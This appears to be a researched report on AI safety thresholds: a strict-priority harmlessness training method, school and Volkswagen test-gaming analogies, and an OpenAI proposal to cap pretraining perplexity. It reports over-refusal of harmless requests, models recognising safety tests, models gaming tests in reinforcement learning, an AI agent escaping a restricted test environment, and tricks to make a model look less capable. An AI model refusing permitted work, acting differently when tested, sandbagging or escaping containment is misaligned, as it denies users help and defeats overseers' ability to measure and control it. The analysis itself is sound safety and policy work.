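The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three collections of risky prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. Higher scores are better.

| Training prompts | Test prompts | Harmlessness, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | SafeRLHF | 9.62 → 9.90 | 5.23 → 7.14 |
| WildGuard | WildGuard | 8.22 → 8.85 | 6.09 → 6.22 |
| SafeRLHF | JailbreakTrigger | 9.07 → 9.80 | 4.99 → 6.35 |
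| SafeRLHF | WildGuard | 8.22 → 9.29 | 6.11 → 5.26 |

In most of these tests, the model became both safer and more helpful. The last row shows a loss of helpfulness, which strict priority permits. A different training formula, DPO, avoided this loss, scoring 9.57 for harmlessness and 6.25 for helpfulness on the same test. The largest loss came from training the model simply to imitate the preferred WildGuard answers, which raised harmlessness to 9.79 but cut helpfulness from 6.09 to 3.20.

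One common reason for low helpfulness is over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues tested models with safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), and Llama 2 refused many of them. The scores in the table do not separate refusals from other unhelpful answers.

Strict priority can encourage over-refusal because hardly any answer is more harmless than a refusal. Huang and colleagues define their goal with a threshold, so helpfulness should decide between answers that are harmless enough. But their rule for choosing the better answer in a pair has no threshold. The objection from tiny risks therefore applies to the rule on a small scale, because a refusal that scores 10 for harmlessness and 2 for helpfulness beats an answer that scores 9 for both.

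The method also weights each pair by the difference between the two answers' total scores. Here the totals are 12 and 18, so the pair gets a large weight and training pushes hard toward the refusal. If the safer answer had scored 10 and 8, the totals would have been equal and the pair would have had no effect. So when two answers differ slightly in harmlessness, the preference for the safer one is strongest when it is far less helpful. Such conflicts may be uncommon in the training data, since the improved answer always beats the others on both qualities.

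Huang and colleagues also compared their method with training on weighted sums. With nine-tenths of the weight on harmlessness, weighted training matched their method's harmlessness score of 9.90 but scored 6.17 on helpfulness, compared with 7.14 for their method. Their method combines strict priority with a step that filters out unreliable scores, and removing that step lowered both helpfulness and harmlessness by more than 0.1. The results are therefore better evidence for the whole method than for strict priority alone.

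Part of the conflict comes from treating an answer and a refusal as the only options. Zhou and colleagues argue that a model should also be able to ask for clarification, admit uncertainty or refer the matter to a person. A model that asks what the user is trying to do can often avoid both a risky answer and a needless refusal.

### What happened in schools and car testing

Pass marks have changed how people behave in other fields. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, introduced in 2002, the United States judged schools largely by how many pupils scored above a proficiency mark. If the mark is 60, a school's result improves when a teacher raises a pupil from 58 to 61, but not from 30 to 45.

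In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), the economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach measured the effect on fifth graders in Chicago by comparing their scores with those of earlier pupils who had done equally well in third grade. Pupils near the middle gained roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, while the lowest-scoring 20% gained nothing. A similar local reform in 1996 had produced much the same pattern. Neal and Schanzenbach concluded that teachers had shifted their attention toward pupils near the pass mark.

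Volkswagen deliberately cheated on emissions tests for its diesel cars. The cars' software detected an official test from signals such as steering, speed and air pressure, and switched on the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide, including roughly half a million in the United States, before regulators exposed it in 2015.

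A test can mislead without any cheating if it is easier than real use. In 2014, the International Council on Clean Transportation put measuring equipment in modern diesel cars from several makers and drove them on ordinary roads. Their nitrogen oxide emissions averaged about seven times the European limit, though all the cars had passed the laboratory test.

AI developers face some of the same incentives. Like a teacher, a developer has limited time and may give more attention to a risk with a formal threshold than to one without. If crossing a capability threshold brings expensive duties, the developer also has a reason not to look too hard for that capability. Like car tests, AI safety tests can differ from real use in ways that the system being tested can detect. Anthropic's August report names this as a limitation of its evidence, since the company's models may recognize tests more often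 than it believes. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognized a test, but a language model could learn to recognize one in training without anyone intending it.

There is much less evidence about how AI developers respond to these incentives. Neal and Schanzenbach could compare thousands of pupils before and after a rule changed, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models, their tests change from one model to the next, and many of their thresholds have no numerical scale. So nobody can check whether results cluster just below a pass mark, as they might if developers were aiming for it.

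Some recent decisions suggest that developers do more than their pass marks require. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company stopped general release of new advanced models in November so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, but only after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment.

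### A limit on perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI proposed a pass mark that would apply to every leading developer. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommended measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, known as pretraining. Its logarithm is the average loss per token:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,$$

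where $N$ is the number of tokens in the test text and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th one. A model that gives every correct token a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69. Better models have lower values.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects important new capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test text, but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed shared limits a week later in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman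 did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Where the limit is set matters because progress has sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated from OpenAI's data that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one.

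Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures, offered to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports two of Anthropic's objections: a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the time to find better ways to train models.

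Perplexity covers only pretraining, so it does not show the large gains that reinforcement learning has already added. Lorica compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity also hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in that time.

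Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the size of this gap for models with downloadable weights. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. The slowdown could be smaller if developers put more work into reinforcement learning once the limit ruled out better pretraining.

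A pass-then-rank criterion would be expected to produce that shift, because once every leading model had reached the limit, developers could compete only on what the limit did not cover. Models have also learned to game tests during the reinforcement learning stage of training, so the shift could make some safety problems worse.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could also game the limit by making a model look worse at predicting text than it is. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contains a Z. A developer could also use a less extreme trick, such as making the model give a one-in-a-million chance to 1% of the tokens in the test text. This would raise its log-perplexity by about 0.13, hiding roughly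 ten months of progress at the recent rate.

Larsen and colleagues expect that competent auditors would catch obvious tricks by inspecting the training method and data, or by briefly training the model further to bring out hidden ability. They are less sure about changes that could have been made for honest reasons, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

Log-perplexity is also hard to compare across companies, because each divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their log-perplexities are 0.69 and 0.50. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that Anthropic's models would look closer to a limit than OpenAI's for this reason. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters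 instead removes the difference, as long as everyone uses the same text. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily supply that text.

Lifting the limit poses a harder problem, because developers could keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then use them all at once. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal because they think even a temporary slowdown is worth having, but they would prefer one that also restricted the buildup of unused methods.

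### The case for bright lines

A bright line is a clear rule that leaves little room for interpretation. Its main advantage is that people agree on it before they know whom it will stop. The people who judge whether a finished model is safe enough often work for the company that wants to release it, and they may know that a rival is about to release one. They can nearly always find another argument that the model is safe, but they cannot raise a measured loss from 0.68 to 0.70 by arguing.

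A fixed pass mark is also easier for outsiders to check, which matters when each company fears being the only one to hold back. Anthropic concedes in its policy that its own approach, which relies on arguments instead of fixed tests, has a weakness here, because companies may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment. Larsen and colleagues think perplexity can be gamed, but less easily than a promise to write a convincing argument for safety.

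A pass mark is partly arbitrary, since a model that scores 0.699 is hardly more dangerous than one that scores 0.701. A rule that is easy to check may also be the wrong rule. According to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. An auditor could verify the wait from a few dates, but the dates would not show whether two weeks is long enough to find a serious problem.

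Some of that arbitrariness matters less if crossing the line triggers a closer examination instead of settling the question. For example, when a model crossed a perplexity limit, an outside body could decide whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for the developer to continue. Because the limit would determine when the examination had to happen, a developer could not avoid it by arguing that its model was safe. The examination would still depend on judgment, and a developer could avoid it by staying just short of the limit.
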